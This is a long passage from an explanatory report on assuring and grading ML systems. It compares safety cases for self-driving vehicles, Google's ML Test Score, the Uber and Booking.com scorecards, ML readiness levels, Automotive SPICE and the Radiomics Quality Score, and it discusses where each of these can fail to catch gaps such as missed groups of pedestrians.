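SPIs make this checking possible. Lagging SPIs, such as crashes and near hits, measure harm directly but take a long time to accumulate. Leading SPIs, such as the rate of perception failures, give earlier warning. The framework connects the two with a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a dangerous one. The tree includes an expected rate for each failure.

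Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if the camera network and the lidar both miss her. The team assumes that the network misses 1 person in 10,000 and the lidar independently misses 1 in 1,000. In service, the network misses 3 in 10,000.

| Invented figures | Assumed | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Network misses a person | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Both miss the same person | 1 in 10 million | 3 in 10 million |
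| Expected network misses in the first 100,000 encounters | 10 | 30 |
| Expected double misses in the first 100,000 encounters | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The company would probably have no collisions in these 100,000 encounters, but 30 network misses instead of 10 would be hard to overlook. However, the calculation depends on the two sensors failing independently, and heavy fog can affect both. The network also cannot record its own misses, so the company has to find them in some other way, for instance by looking for people whom the lidar detected and the camera did not, or people whom the camera first detected at 15 metres although they must have been visible at 40.

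Wagner and Carlan want companies to keep safety cases "live", with links to the newest test results and automatic checks for the effects of each change. They admit this will take developers time. Writing SPIs and automating change analysis are slow and difficult, and somebody has to approve them before launch. Companies also need to decide in advance what to do when an SPI shows that a claim has failed, because the safest response, grounding the fleet, also stops the service.

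Wagner and Carlan also report that teams within many companies have conflicting views of risk, and that regulators often get an incomplete and optimistic picture. They warn against launching with low standards on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs, and against neglecting well-known engineering practice because good practice for ML is still immature. These observations are plausible, and Wagner and Carlan have seen several companies from the inside. But they do not present any client's safety case or report how often the problems occurred, so a reader cannot tell whether the framework helped to solve them.

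### What developers say about their own safety cases

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has described its experience in the most detail. It bought Uber ATG in 2021 and adopted the unit's framework. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) explains how the company uses it. Beuse is the same safety specialist who had worked for Uber. The framework contains every claim Aurora thinks it may need. For each type of vehicle and use, staff build a separate safety case by selecting the relevant claims and collecting evidence for them.

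The two main safety cases in 2023 covered trucks and cars with a trained operator on board and commercial driving without one. The driverless case omits claims about hiring and training operators and adds others, such as the claim that the vehicle can bring itself to a safe state after a fault. It also has to rely more on the evidence about perception, because no operator can brake for a pedestrian the software has missed.

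Aurora found UL 4600 comprehensive in many respects, but the standard deliberately leaves out test drives that depend on a human supervisor. Aurora was driving that way when it made the first of these safety cases, so it wrote the claims about supervised driving itself. Beuse and Lieu also report that each claim needs one person responsible for its evidence, which is hard to arrange when several departments contribute. They add that outsiders struggle to follow a safety case that may refer to hundreds or thousands of pieces of evidence.

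Aurora has also reported its progress as a readiness percentage, which measures how complete a safety case is. A percentage is easy to communicate but can mislead. If staff have finished 490 of a safety case's 500 equally weighted claims, it is 98% complete, but the ten unfinished claims could all be about pedestrians at night. If engineers then discover a new hazard and add 50 claims, the figure falls to 89%, even though the company now understands the risks better. Weighting the claims by importance would help with the first problem, but someone at the company would have to choose the weights.

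Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has its own method. In *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023), the company argues that a safety case must not only show that a vehicle is ready but also justify the criteria for readiness and show that the evaluation methods are credible. SMIRK had borrowed its numbers for this step. According to Wagner and Carlan, Waymo's top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, and the company classifies hazards as coming from the vehicle's architecture, driving behaviour or operation. A separate credibility assessment examines the argument and the evidence.

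Gatik, which delivers goods for Walmart and other retailers, calls UL 4600 "the ideal foundation" for its safety case framework in a statement quoted by UL Standards & Engagement. Fratrik and Nneji list many other companies under industry support for the standard, including Argo AI, Baidu, Intel and Nissan, as well as insurers such as Liberty Mutual and Munich Re.

These statements differ greatly in strength. A company can support a standard without using it, use it as a foundation without meeting every requirement, or believe it meets every requirement before any independent assessor has agreed. Gatik's statement describes its starting point, not the result of an assessment.

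The biggest gap in the public record is a complete argument for an ML component in one of these vehicles. Aurora has published the top four levels of its argument, which stop well above the level of any single network. A complete argument for Aurora's or Waymo's pedestrian detection would give the miss rate the company accepts and how it derived it, the make-up of the training data, the results for children and for people in unusual clothes, and the tests the company repeats after each update. The SMIRK team published nearly all of this for an imaginary country road. Outsiders can see what kinds of claims the developers of vehicles on real roads intend to support, but cannot check whether the evidence supports them.

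Commercial secrecy explains part of this. Training data and test results are valuable to competitors, and lawyers could use a published list of known weaknesses in court. Companies could still publish a summary for each component with its limits and results by group. Beuse and Lieu write that every company in the field should openly share its safety case.

### A second standard and a proposed US law

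UL 4600 is no longer the only standard written for vehicles without a human driver. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, propose using UL 4600 with ISO 5083, which covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving. They use UL 4600 for the structure of the safety case and for its coverage of tools, infrastructure and safety culture. ISO 5083 adds risk criteria, validation metrics and cybersecurity, which UL 4600 mostly leaves to other standards.

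Combining UL 4600 with ISO 5083 makes sense because UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk. For the pedestrian detector, UL 4600 would be the reason to have a false negative limit, and ISO 5083 could help the team justify the value of that limit. But a team that follows both has more requirements to trace, some of which overlap. Mudunuri and colleagues base their argument for the combination on the contents of the standards, so it is weaker evidence than experience from a vehicle programme would be.

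The proposed BUILD America 250 Act would create the first US federal framework for autonomous commercial trucks that cross state lines. According to UL Standards & Engagement, the bill would require each manufacturer to establish a safety case, with arguments and evidence, that its truck is at least as safe as one without an automated driving system. The organisation recommends UL 4600 for this purpose, but it publishes the standard and so has an interest in the outcome.

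Unlike UL 4600, the bill would require a comparison with conventional trucks. If those trucks have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the calculation used for the pedestrian detector implies that a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. A new manufacturer has driven far fewer miles than that, so it would have to argue from less serious crashes, simulations and component tests, and regulators would have to decide how much of that evidence to accept.

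Aurora opposed a mandate in 2023. Beuse and Lieu fear that a legal duty would lead companies to tick boxes for an inspector instead of examining themselves carefully. The one-line answer about the pedestrian detector shows that this fear is reasonable, since it gives both compulsory numbers and would still be useless. However, a company can write the same line voluntarily, and nobody outside would know as long as the company may keep its safety case private. Regulators who could read and reject the argument could at least ask what the company had counted as a miss.

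## Google's ML Test Score applied to 36 teams

Self-driving companies rarely publish the weaknesses they find in their own ML components. Google has published some from its online products, without naming the products. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) presents a rubric of 28 tests and reports what they learned when they went through it with 36 Google teams. They drew the tests from systems such as the one that predicts which ads people will click.

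Most of these systems retrain continuously on new logs and must return predictions within a fraction of a second. An ad system also gets almost immediate feedback on its predictions, because the user either clicks or doesn't, while a pedestrian detector gets no such feedback. Breck and colleagues nevertheless expect most of their tests to apply to other kinds of ML, including models that a company trains rarely and installs on users' devices.

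### The programme it copied

The rubric was modelled on Test Certified, an earlier Google programme for ordinary software. According to Google's *Testing Overview*, volunteers devised it to help projects whose code was almost impossible to test. It had five levels, from basic steps such as tracking test coverage to running every test automatically, and a team could climb one level in a quarter. An internal dashboard showed each team's level, and teams soon began to compete. The volunteers had considered asking management to make testing compulsory but decided that this would slow them down.

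Test Certified helped more than 1,500 projects before Google replaced it with an automated approach in 2015. The company later launched a tool that continuously collects dozens of measurements and rates each project from one to five. *What's your ML Test Score?* (Sculley, 2016) presented the ML version at a workshop. The authors then returned to talking with teams, interviewing them under the name ML Test Certified. Interviews can uncover things that no tool measures, but the scores depend on what each team says about itself.

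### Four groups of seven tests

Each test is a statement that should be true of the system. In the table, a "feature" is an input to a model, such as a user's country or the time of day.

| Data | Model | Infrastructure | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A schema records what each feature should look like | Colleagues review the model's specification, and the team stores it | Training twice gives the same model | The team hears about changes in systems it depends on |
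| Every feature helps | Better test results mean better results for users | Unit tests cover the model's specification | Inputs match the schema |
| No feature costs too much | The team has tuned the training settings | An automated test runs the whole pipeline | Features have the same values in training and live use |
| Features obey the project's rules | The team knows how much an old model loses in quality | An automatic check can block a bad model | The model is not too old |
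| Privacy controls protect the data | A simpler model does no better | Engineers can follow one example through the model | No invalid numbers appear |
| The team can add features quickly | Quality is sufficient in every important group | New models first get a small share of live traffic | Speed and memory use have not worsened |
| Tests cover the code that creates features | The team has checked that the model serves all users well | The team can quickly return to the previous model | Predictions have not worsened |

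A schema could state, for example, that adults are between one and ten feet tall, so that software can flag records outside that range. Testing by group matters because accuracy can rise 1% worldwide while falling 50% in one country. Breck and colleagues often trace such problems to training data that was lost or arrived late.

The third monitoring test checks for training/serving skew, in which a feature has different values in live use than it would have had in training. This happens because engineers often write the code for a feature twice, once for flexible experiments and once for a fast live service. If the training code writes a category as "HomeScreen" and the live code writes "homescreen", the model receives a category that was not in its training data. The predictions get worse without anything crashing. A team can test for skew by recording a sample of live inputs and checking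 that they are identical to the training values for the same cases.

The rubric leaves out general good practice that teams still need, such as testing the rest of the code and controlling releases. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that the software around the model works.

### How the points add up

A team earns half a point for carrying out a test by hand, provided that it documents and distributes the results. It earns a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. Each group can therefore contribute up to seven points, and the final score is the lowest of the four totals:

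score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring)

| Score | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0 | More a research project than a product |
| Above 0, up to 1 | Some testing, but there may be serious holes in reliability |
| Above 1, up to 2 | A first pass at the basics; may need more investment |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Reasonably tested; more automation may be possible |
| Above 3, up to 5 | Strong automated testing and monitoring, fit for mission-critical systems |
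| Above 5 | Exceptional automated testing and monitoring |

Suppose a team has 4 points for data, 3.5 for the model, 5 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring. Its score is 1, the lowest of the four. The average is about 3.4, which is three bands higher. The monitoring point comes from two tests that the team does by hand. If it automates one of them, the score rises to 1.5 and the team moves up a band. The infrastructure points come from three automated tests and four manual ones. Automating three of the manual tests would raise the infrastructure total to 6.5, but the score would still be 1.

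Breck and colleagues chose the minimum of the area scores because they consider all four areas essential. They admit that this can hide an individual engineer's work, and they did not know how it would affect the rubric's adoption. They also write that implementing any test will raise the score, but under their own formula only tests in the lowest-scoring area can raise it. If two areas tie for the lowest score, the team has to improve both.

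The bands can also overrate a team. A team that does all 28 tests by hand gets 3.5 points in every group, which puts it in the band for strong automated testing. Because every test carries the same weight, another team could score 6 by automating six tests in each group without checking for skew or comparing quality between countries. The ML Test Score paper calibrated the bands on a number of Google's systems and found that they generally matched people's other impressions of those systems. It does not report whether teams with low scores had more failures.

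### What 36 teams had missed

The 36 teams came from a variety of Google product areas. Breck and colleagues published the average score for each test but no overall score for any team, so readers cannot tell how many teams were even "reasonably tested". The paper also mentions a survey of several dozen Google teams, probably the same ones, in which no test had been adopted by more than 80% of teams. For most tests, at least half of the teams had earned some points, from which Breck and colleagues infer that teams find the tests worth doing. The result also shows that a decade of encouraging engineers to test ordinary code had not been enough to make the ML tests routine.

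The individual cases are more informative than these percentages. One team discovered a thousand-line file that created its model's features and had no tests. Errors in such code are hard to notice later because they can affect the training and test data in the same way, so the model looks fine when the team evaluates it.

Another team, which ran a global service, realised during the interview that it had no way to detect poor predictions in a single country. It had relied heavily on its members' own use of the product, which does little to protect users unlike them.

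A speech team was confident that its system could not be biased, since it only received "vectors of numbers". The interviewers asked whether the team had checked how well the system worked for African American Vernacular English, or whether the people it hired to score the results were diverse. After a long pause, the team agreed that it had not considered this and would address it.

Several teams left checks to somebody else. Some assumed that the larger service supplying their features would catch any data errors, but the people running that service might have had no reason to check for the errors that mattered to these teams. Others delivered their predictions through a larger system and expected its engineers to notice problems, but a small component's errors can be hard to spot in a large system. A hospital and a manufacturer could likewise each rely on the other to check imaging software.

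In each of these cases, asking a question was enough to expose the gap. Some teams also learned in the interviews about Google testing tools they had never heard of. The interviews motivated one team to start testing its feature code and others to automate checks they had been doing by hand. Breck and colleagues did not report a second round of interviews, and no later scores for these teams seem to have been published. The study is therefore good evidence that a checklist finds gaps in experienced teams' practices, but much weaker evidence that the teams closed them.

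### Why the most important test was rare

Breck and colleagues call the check for training/serving skew perhaps the most important test and one of the least implemented. Skew had caused problems in live products across many teams, but it is hard to test for.

Convenience seems to have strongly influenced which tests teams ran. Many teams tried new models on a small share of live traffic first, usually because their release tools made this easy. One team without such tools had done it once and found it so painful that it vowed never to repeat it. Far fewer teams tested the whole pipeline from raw data to live service. Those that did often left out training, which usually consisted of improvised scripts and manual steps.

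"The ML Test Score" recommends building the tests into shared platforms. It scores an imaginary system that uses TFX, Google's platform for ML pipelines, and follows TFX's standard advice. That system rates as "reasonably tested" before its team does anything more. No real system on TFX had yet been scored.

Two years later, hundreds of Google's product teams were using a data validation system that is part of TFX, according to *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019). The system checked several petabytes of data a day, and its reported benefits include earlier detection of errors and fewer hours spent debugging. This suggests that the platform did more to spread data checks than interviews with 36 teams could have, although the paper's abstract gives no ML Test Scores for comparing the two.

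Teams outside Google also struggle with automation. *Automated data validation in machine learning systems*, by Amazon researchers, finds that many industrial ML systems do not make full use of data validation and names lack of automation as a key reason. Culture is also a problem, as *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025) reports that many ML developers have little background in software testing and that teams often see testing as an obstacle to working quickly. One practitioner's advice for building a testing culture was to "start measuring it", which is also the idea behind the ML Test Score.

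AI agents could take over some of this work. *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites the rubric as a source on the risks of putting ML into production. It contains 212 programming tasks drawn from 31 public ML projects, in areas such as data pipelines, live service and monitoring. The best of six agents solved 31.2% of the tasks but passed 68.7% of the individual tests. Many of its solutions were therefore partly right, and an engineer who only glanced at one might well accept it.

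### Images, sound and missing labels

Breck and colleagues also asked the teams what was wrong with the rubric. Teams that worked only with images or audio felt that many of the data tests did not apply to them. A pedestrian detector has the same problem because its inputs are pixels, which nobody chose one by one, so it makes little sense to ask whether each one helps or uses too many resources. The scoring rules make no allowance for tests that don't apply. A team that gets no points for three of the data tests can score at most 4, or at most 2 if it gets none for five.

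The more serious problem is that none of the data tests directly concerns whether a set of pictures contains enough distant pedestrians, the gap Gauerhof and colleagues found in JAAD, or enough women with dense breast tissue. One of the model tests, measuring quality for each group, might reveal such a gap, but only if the team thinks of the right groups and has enough pictures of them.

In reply to the objection, Breck and colleagues recommend looking through the raw data by hand and using methods such as LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. These checks can reveal a suspiciously consistent background. A network may learn to look for stripes if most of the pedestrians in its training pictures are on zebra crossings, or to recognise a particular hospital's scanner if most of the scans with cancer come from that hospital.

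Testing image data remained difficult after 2017. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (Song, Borg and colleagues, 2022) describes work with the camera manufacturer Axis Communications, whose most important question about ML testing was how to test data. Four researchers and four of the company's practitioners reviewed 180 studies and examined in depth the 35 most relevant to this question. None perfectly matched what the company wanted to know.

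Other Google teams objected that they had no labels, or that labels were extremely expensive. Without labels, a team cannot easily check a model's quality before release or measure how much an old model has deteriorated. This problem is unusually severe in medical imaging, where labeling requires specialists' time. Such a team could lose points even if it works carefully, because labels are slow and expensive to obtain.

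One team's data was so diverse that hiring people to label it proved infeasible. The team wrote simple rules to produce the labels and trained a model on them, although ML experts had said this would never work. Human raters judged the rules good and the model much better. But the rubric has no test for the rules themselves, as its authors acknowledge. This gap matters because the wildfire detector's failure over cities may have come from labels produced by software.

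Some of the infrastructure tests also need to change when errors can injure people. An online shop can try a new model on 1% of its customers and withdraw it if sales fall. A carmaker that tested a new pedestrian detector this way would put pedestrians at risk. It could instead run the new detector alongside the old one without letting it control the brakes.

### Points for running a test

The score measures how thoroughly a team tests. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, describes the rubric's purpose similarly. Breck and colleagues tell teams to fix the system whenever a test fails, but the formula awards points for running the test, regardless of the result. For example, a team would get its full point for testing by group even if its software reported every night that the detector misses too many children.

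None of the 28 tests requires a hazard analysis. "The ML Test Score" gives an error rate below 5% in each group as an example of a release limit, and suggests basing the limits for live monitoring on the model's quality at launch. That is sensible for an ad system that was already making money, but for a pedestrian detector it would mean accepting whatever miss rate the first version had, without asking how many collisions would follow. Manufacturers A and B in Laher and colleagues' review had similarly treated accuracy as if it showed safety.

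A high score can still support part of a safety argument. For example, it is some evidence that engineers would notice a faulty update or could quickly return to the previous model. But because a well-tested pipeline can deploy a model that rejects construction workers, Borg and colleagues needed a different kind of evidence for SMIRK.

### How others have used the rubric

Most published reactions recommend or analyse the rubric, and no other company seems to have published scores for its own teams. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) recommends this kind of scorecard for the review held when a team integrates a model into an existing product. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) objects that the rubric was designed for traditional ML and does not address the challenges of generative AI. A chatbot, for instance, can give many acceptable answers to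 one question, so its developers cannot always check a reply against a single label.

The most detailed outside assessment comes from the travel company Booking.com. In *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (Chouliaras, Kiełczewski and colleagues, 2023), two raters judged how strongly each of the 28 tests contributes to 29 aspects of quality, such as accuracy, fairness and readability. Together, the tests adequately covered 17 of the 29 aspects. A collection of 45 practices from other researchers covered 25, and a set of seven from Microsoft covered nine.

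The rubric was weakest on what helps people work together, including clear ownership. This fits the interviews, in which several Google teams had assumed that someone else was checking their data or predictions. The interviewers noticed this, but a team filling in the rubric alone might miss it.

Chouliaras and colleagues then combined these collections with Booking.com's own practices and looked for a small selection that would cover as many aspects as possible. Five of the 24 practices they ended up with come from Google's rubric:

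- removing redundant features
- testing the code that creates features
- beating a simple baseline
- monitoring the model's age
- checking that computing performance has not worsened

The selection has no test for training/serving skew, although its broader monitoring practices might catch some cases. It favours practices that improve many aspects of quality at once, whereas Breck and colleagues stressed skew because they had seen it cause failures in live products. Booking.com used its list of quality aspects to develop its own scorecard, described in *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025).

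## Readiness levels, company scorecards and process grades

Booking.com and Uber each built a scorecard for ML systems that already serve customers. Uber's former self-driving unit had written a safety case framework for its cars, but Uber grades the models that forecast demand, detect fraud and estimate arrival times.

### Pass or fail at Uber

Uber's *Model Excellence Scores* describes five indicators that software can measure without anyone filling in a form.

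| Indicator | What Uber measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Missing values, missing or duplicate data, differences between regions | Percentage |
| Freshness | How recent the training data are | Same scale for every model |
| Drift | Changes over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them | 0 to 1 |
| Interpretability | Whether predictions come with explanations, and the confidence in these | 0 to 1 |
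| Accuracy | Results on live traffic | 0 to 1 |

The common scales let managers combine results from very different models. For each indicator, the team that owns the model sets a target range. Uber then combines the results into a pass or fail for each use of ML, using a rule it does not publish. If an indicator misses its target, the owners of that model and of related models get an alert.

A pass therefore means that the model meets the standard its owners set. Some teams also choose their own measure. For arrival times, Uber uses the average error instead of the root mean square error, even though the latter penalises large errors more heavily. If one model is wrong by four minutes on each of five trips, and another is exactly right on four trips but wrong by 20 minutes on the fifth, both have an average error of four minutes, but their root mean square errors are 4 and 8.9. The average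 may well suit people waiting for a taxi, but a single large error in a pedestrian detector could lead to a collision.

Uber reports a 60% improvement in the overall prediction performance of its models, but does not state how many models this covers, over what period, or what the percentage refers to. It could mean smaller errors, or more models within their targets. It is very unlikely to be a rise in the area under the ROC curve, because a model that started at 0.8 would end up above the maximum of 1. Other effects are easier to interpret. The average age of the models fell, and the scores led Uber to build a tool that periodically retunes all its models.

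### Hundreds of systems at Booking.com

Booking.com has published much more about how its grades work. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* divides quality into 25 attributes, most of which have a minimal and a full requirement. For testability, for example, tests must cover at least 20% of the code to meet the minimal requirement and 80% to meet the full one. A system that meets the full requirement has no gap (0), one that meets only the minimal requirement has a small gap (1), and one that meets neither has a large gap (2). The score is:

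quality score = 100 × (1 − sum of the gaps / 50)

A team loses two points for a small gap and four for a large one, whatever the attribute. For example, a team that never checked its model for bias loses as many points as one whose model cannot handle extra traffic.

The company also assigns each system a maturity level from 1 to 5, which gives some attributes more weight than others. Even level 1 requires an owner, compliance with rules on personal data, and a check for bias that found none. A system whose only gap is a missing bias check would score 96 but not reach level 1, while a system that only just meets the level 1 requirements would score 30. A manager who looks at only one of the two numbers could therefore misjudge the system.

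An experimental system needs level 1, an ordinary live system level 3 and a critical one level 5. A live system is critical if any of the following is true:

- it is in the top third by number of requests
- more than four teams or products depend on it
- it brings in over 1% of yearly revenue
- it has strategic importance

These are sensible tests for a travel company, but none of them measures whether a mistake could injure someone. A model that recognises a rare emergency might get few requests and generate no revenue, so only the last condition could make it critical.

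The scorecard also has little about training data. Chouliaras and colleagues left data quality out of the attributes the scorecard is based on, because separate quality models already cover it. The scorecard does require teams to validate input data and filter out bots, but a team could do both and still have a data set that contains no children.

### What the grades changed at Booking.com

Booking.com's rollout took two years and began with a search for all its ML systems, some of which ran outside the central platform and lacked crucial documentation. The company then set up a registry. Software reads it every month and identifies nearly all the gaps, although people still have to judge how readable and modular the code is. Heads of department receive a monthly report that compares their systems with the company average. The report has served as an unofficial leaderboard, much as the Test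 Certified dashboard did at Google.

The search for owners exposed problems that accuracy tests would not have found. Some teams didn't know they owned a system because they had inherited it when another team dissolved. Others had nobody who could maintain their systems. Some owners on record were senior managers with no technical background in the system. In one case, one team built a model that recommended departure airports, another maintained its data and a third used its output. When a data source failed, the model started to recommend the most popular airport in the data set. A review later found that gaps in ownership, testing and monitoring had delayed the discovery of the problem.

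Booking.com also compared old systems with simple alternatives in live experiments. The alternatives usually did at least as well as systems with no retraining schedule, even though those systems had beaten such baselines when they were new. Separate experiments on systems without a clear owner led the company to remove dozens of them, and some of these experiments improved business results. Efficiency gains were also large, with one team cutting its training time from seven hours to under one without losing performance.

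Practitioners objected that the required test coverage and retraining frequency were arbitrary and too strict. The company offered training, dropped some requirements, and pointed out that it had taken thresholds from industry standards or from the distribution of values across its own systems. That distribution is a weak justification, because a threshold that colleagues can reach may still be too low, as with the 93% accuracy in SMIRK.

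Scores rose steadily during the rollout, and fewer systems scored very low. *Maturity Framework* shows this in charts but has no comparison group, and the systems whose progress it follows took part voluntarily, so the framework's own effect is uncertain. Part of any improvement also comes from shared tools. Every system on the central platform met the requirements for availability, usability and scalability, and the company expected a new monitoring platform to close the monitoring gap for all systems without extra work by the teams. The removal of useless models is better evidence that grading had an effect, because live experiments confirmed that customers did not need them.

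### Readiness levels before launch

A team that is still deciding whether to build a product cannot yet use a scorecard for live systems. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* adapts a scale that NASA uses for spacecraft technology. A technology moves up a level only after a review, and the reviewers change as it advances.

| Level | Stage | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | The head of the research team checks whether the idea is mathematically sound |
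| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Fellow researchers check the early experiments |
| 2 | Proof of principle | The results must support the research claims and be reproducible |
| 3 | System development | Engineers join and check the code and interfaces |
| 4 | Proof of concept | The team demonstrates a practical use on real data |
| 5 | ML capability | The research tests must be complete, and the product requirements are up for review |
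| 6 | Application development | Reviewers check code, ethics and compliance with the law |
| 7 | Integration | Reviewers check the data pipelines and tests |
| 8 | Flight-ready | All interested groups go through every requirement and decide whether to launch |
| 9 | Deployment | Owners repeat the review at regular intervals |

A system gets the level of its least mature part, just as the ML Test Score is set by its lowest-scoring area. A braking system with a camera network at level 8 and a new out-of-distribution detector at level 4 would be at level 4. If a team changes any part of a live system, that part must return to level 7 or earlier, so the team must repeat the integration tests after retraining a network. A short document called a TRL Card accompanies the technology and records its data, known limits and intended use.

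One of the medical cases began at level 0, with mathematical work on how to arrange unlabelled data. At levels 3 to 5, reviewers directed it towards finding defects in metal surfaces and helping pathologists examine brain tissue for cancer. They asked for confidence estimates and for an expert to remain involved. They also worried that pathologists would mainly give the software slides they found difficult, which would skew the data for later versions. A pharmaceutical company took over the medical product, which the documentation is supposed to have made easier. The example card for the medical software lists an accuracy above 97% on five main kinds of brain cancer and includes a warning that a change of scanner requires retraining. It also lists S. Wozniak and S. Jobs as the product's owner and reviewer, so it is probably at least partly a mock-up.

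In the factory version, the balance between missed defects and false alarms differed between sites. The team added a check for this to its automated tests.

A second vision project, an app that recognises and classifies rubbish for recycling, entered at level 4 because it used an existing network. The real photographs were unbalanced and poorly labelled, so the team generated more images with a simulator and tested whether the real and simulated images had similar statistics. Users could correct the app's first prediction, which could hide a slow decline in the network's performance until an unusual object made the whole app fail. The team therefore tested for changes in the data at several points in the process. SMIRK's developers also relied on synthetic images, but had no real ones for comparison.

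In the other medical case, software suggests diagnoses by estimating which symptoms would disappear if a particular disease were cured. Doctors specified how risk factors, diseases and symptoms cause one another, and independent groups of clinicians checked the result. Much of this account describes what the levels would require of such a project, so it is closer to a worked example than a record of reviews.

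The paper often states what would have gone wrong without the levels, for instance that a team would probably have overlooked unbalanced data. This is plausible, because reviewers from other fields notice different things. But people who promote the method reported all the cases, and they give no comparison with similar projects, count of errors caught or figures on time spent. The cases are therefore poor evidence that the levels improved the products, although they show that teams can fit quite different projects into the ten levels.

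### Grading a car supplier's process

A carmaker that buys a pedestrian detector can commission an assessment of the supplier's development process, even though it may never see how the supplier trained the detector. Automotive SPICE, owned by the German car industry association VDA, is a model for such assessments. Drafts go back to 2005. Version 4.0, VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment Model* (2023), added machine learning. The working group that maintains the model includes BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Bosch and NVIDIA, according to Harman's *Automotive SPICE 4.1* (2026).

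Qualified assessors interview staff, examine documents and give each process a capability level. At level 1, the supplier does the work and gets the expected results. At level 2, it also plans the work and controls the documents, and at level 3 it follows a standard process across the organisation. The scale continues to 5, but most assessments in the industry stop at 3, so VDA's *Automotive SPICE Guidelines* (review draft, March 2026) has no rating rules for levels 4 and 5.

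Machine learning is one of four engineering modules, and whoever commissions the assessment selects the modules that fit the product. The machine learning module has four engineering processes and one data management process.

| Process | What the supplier does | Rule in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Derives ML requirements, including those for data, from the software requirements | "Partially achieved" at best if the data requirements leave out what the data must cover or, for example, how good the labels must be |
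| Architecture | Chooses the type of model, its settings and the supporting software | "Partially achieved" at best if parts needed for training, deployment or testing are missing |
| Training | Optimises the model to meet the requirements | No penalty for methods that need no separate validation data at the start |
| Testing | Tests the trained model and the version for the car | "Partially achieved" at best if the team uses test data to make major changes to the model |

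Each limit applies to one practice within a process, so the assessors still have to judge the process as a whole.

The rule on test data addresses a common way to get a falsely good result. A supplier might find that its detector misses people at dusk, adjust the model until it recognises them in those same test pictures, and then report the new score. VDA warns that every such adjustment leaks information about the test data into the model. But assessors should not mark a supplier down just for retraining several times, since the first attempt may fail. The separate test of the deployed model matches what Paterson and colleagues recommend for the stop sign detector.

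A minor update, version 4.1, was due in the summer of 2026. Harman, a member of the working group, reports that it removes the practice of setting objectives for how much computing power and memory an ML architecture may use. The draft guidelines still describe such objectives as required. Resource use affects safety in an emergency brake, as Bennaceur and colleagues found with their larger, slower network. Suppliers can and should still include a time limit in their ML requirements.

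No carmaker or supplier appears to have published its grades for these ML processes. The available criticism comes from analysis of the written requirements. Lami and Falcini (2026), in *Critical Analysis of ASPICE® 4.0 Machine Learning Engineering Process Requirements*, compare the new processes with current ML practice and describe them as a "first baseline". Their comparison helps the working group revise the text, but it cannot show whether suppliers with higher levels deliver better detectors.

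### Thousands of scores for imaging research

In medical imaging, by contrast, thousands of scores have been published, but none for a product. The Radiomics Quality Score grades research studies in radiomics, where researchers calculate many numerical features from a scan, such as the texture of a tumour, and use them to predict something about the patient. Readers of the finished paper score it on 16 criteria, for a total between −8 and 36 points. A study can earn seven points for following new patients forward in time and up to five for testing its model on outside data sets.

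*Evaluating the impact of the Radiomics Quality Score* (Barry, Kendrick and colleagues, 2025) gathered 3,258 scores from 117 systematic reviews. Some studies were scored more than once, for example because they appeared in several reviews. The average score was 9.4 points, or 26% of the maximum, and only 7% of the scores reached half the maximum. An earlier analysis of 44 reviews, *Systematic review of the radiomics quality score applications*, had found a median of 21%.

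Researchers introduced the score in October 2017. Studies published before 2018 averaged 5.6 points, and later ones averaged 10.1. Some authors may have planned their work with the criteria in mind, but the field was also maturing, and the data cannot separate the two effects. Despite the higher scores, most models are still not close to clinical use, and Barry and colleagues conclude that the studies rarely provide the evidence to justify it.

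The reviews also show that even a short rubric is hard to apply consistently. Barry and colleagues could check the individual criteria in 98 reviews and found mistakes in 39 of them. For instance, a study either gains or loses three points for how it reduces the number of features, so a reader who awards zero has made an error. The mistakes raised the average score by only 0.3 points, but they could still distort a comparison between two particular studies. *Systematic review with radiomics quality score of cholangiocarcinoma*, a review of research on bile duct cancer, reports that measures of agreement between readers range from 0.57 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Booking.com avoids much of this disagreement because software fills in most of its scorecard, but the software can only grade what the registry records.

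Of the 130 reviews that Barry and colleagues examined, 60 criticised the score. The most common complaint, in 21 reviews, was that some criteria are unrealistic. For example, the bile duct review notes that researchers who work from old patient records can rarely scan a test object or take images at several points in time. Its successor, version 2.0, has 42 items and a maximum of 56 points. *Predicting T790M mutation status in non-small cell lung cancer based on radiomics* already uses version 2.0 to grade studies that predict a genetic mutation from lung scans. Version 2.0 still grades research, so a hospital cannot use it to decide whether a product such as the Paige software is safe in its own laboratory.

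### The construction worker under each grade

SMIRK's safety cage rejected many images of a construction worker because the training data included nobody like him. Each product and process scheme gives a team some chance of noticing such a problem, but none makes its grade depend on it.

| Grade | What could reveal the problem | Why the grade could still be good |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's pass or fail | Accuracy in live use, if somebody labels the images | Construction workers are rare, so the average hardly changes |
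| Booking.com's score and level | The bias check, if it includes clothing | A team may check only age and sex |
| Readiness level | Tests of critical scenarios at level 7 | Reviewers may not think of construction workers |
| Automotive SPICE level | Data requirements that list clothing | Assessors grade how the supplier works, not how many people the detector misses |

A good average can hide poor performance on construction workers, as it did for women with very dense breast tissue. If one pedestrian in 500 is a construction worker, and a detector misses half of them but only 1% of everyone else, its overall miss rate is 1.1%, well within a limit of 2%. The same data would disprove a claim that the car detects construction workers as reliably as other people, but someone would have to think of making that claim.

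The imaging score has the same limitation. A study can earn the points for testing a model at other hospitals even if the model does badly in such a group.

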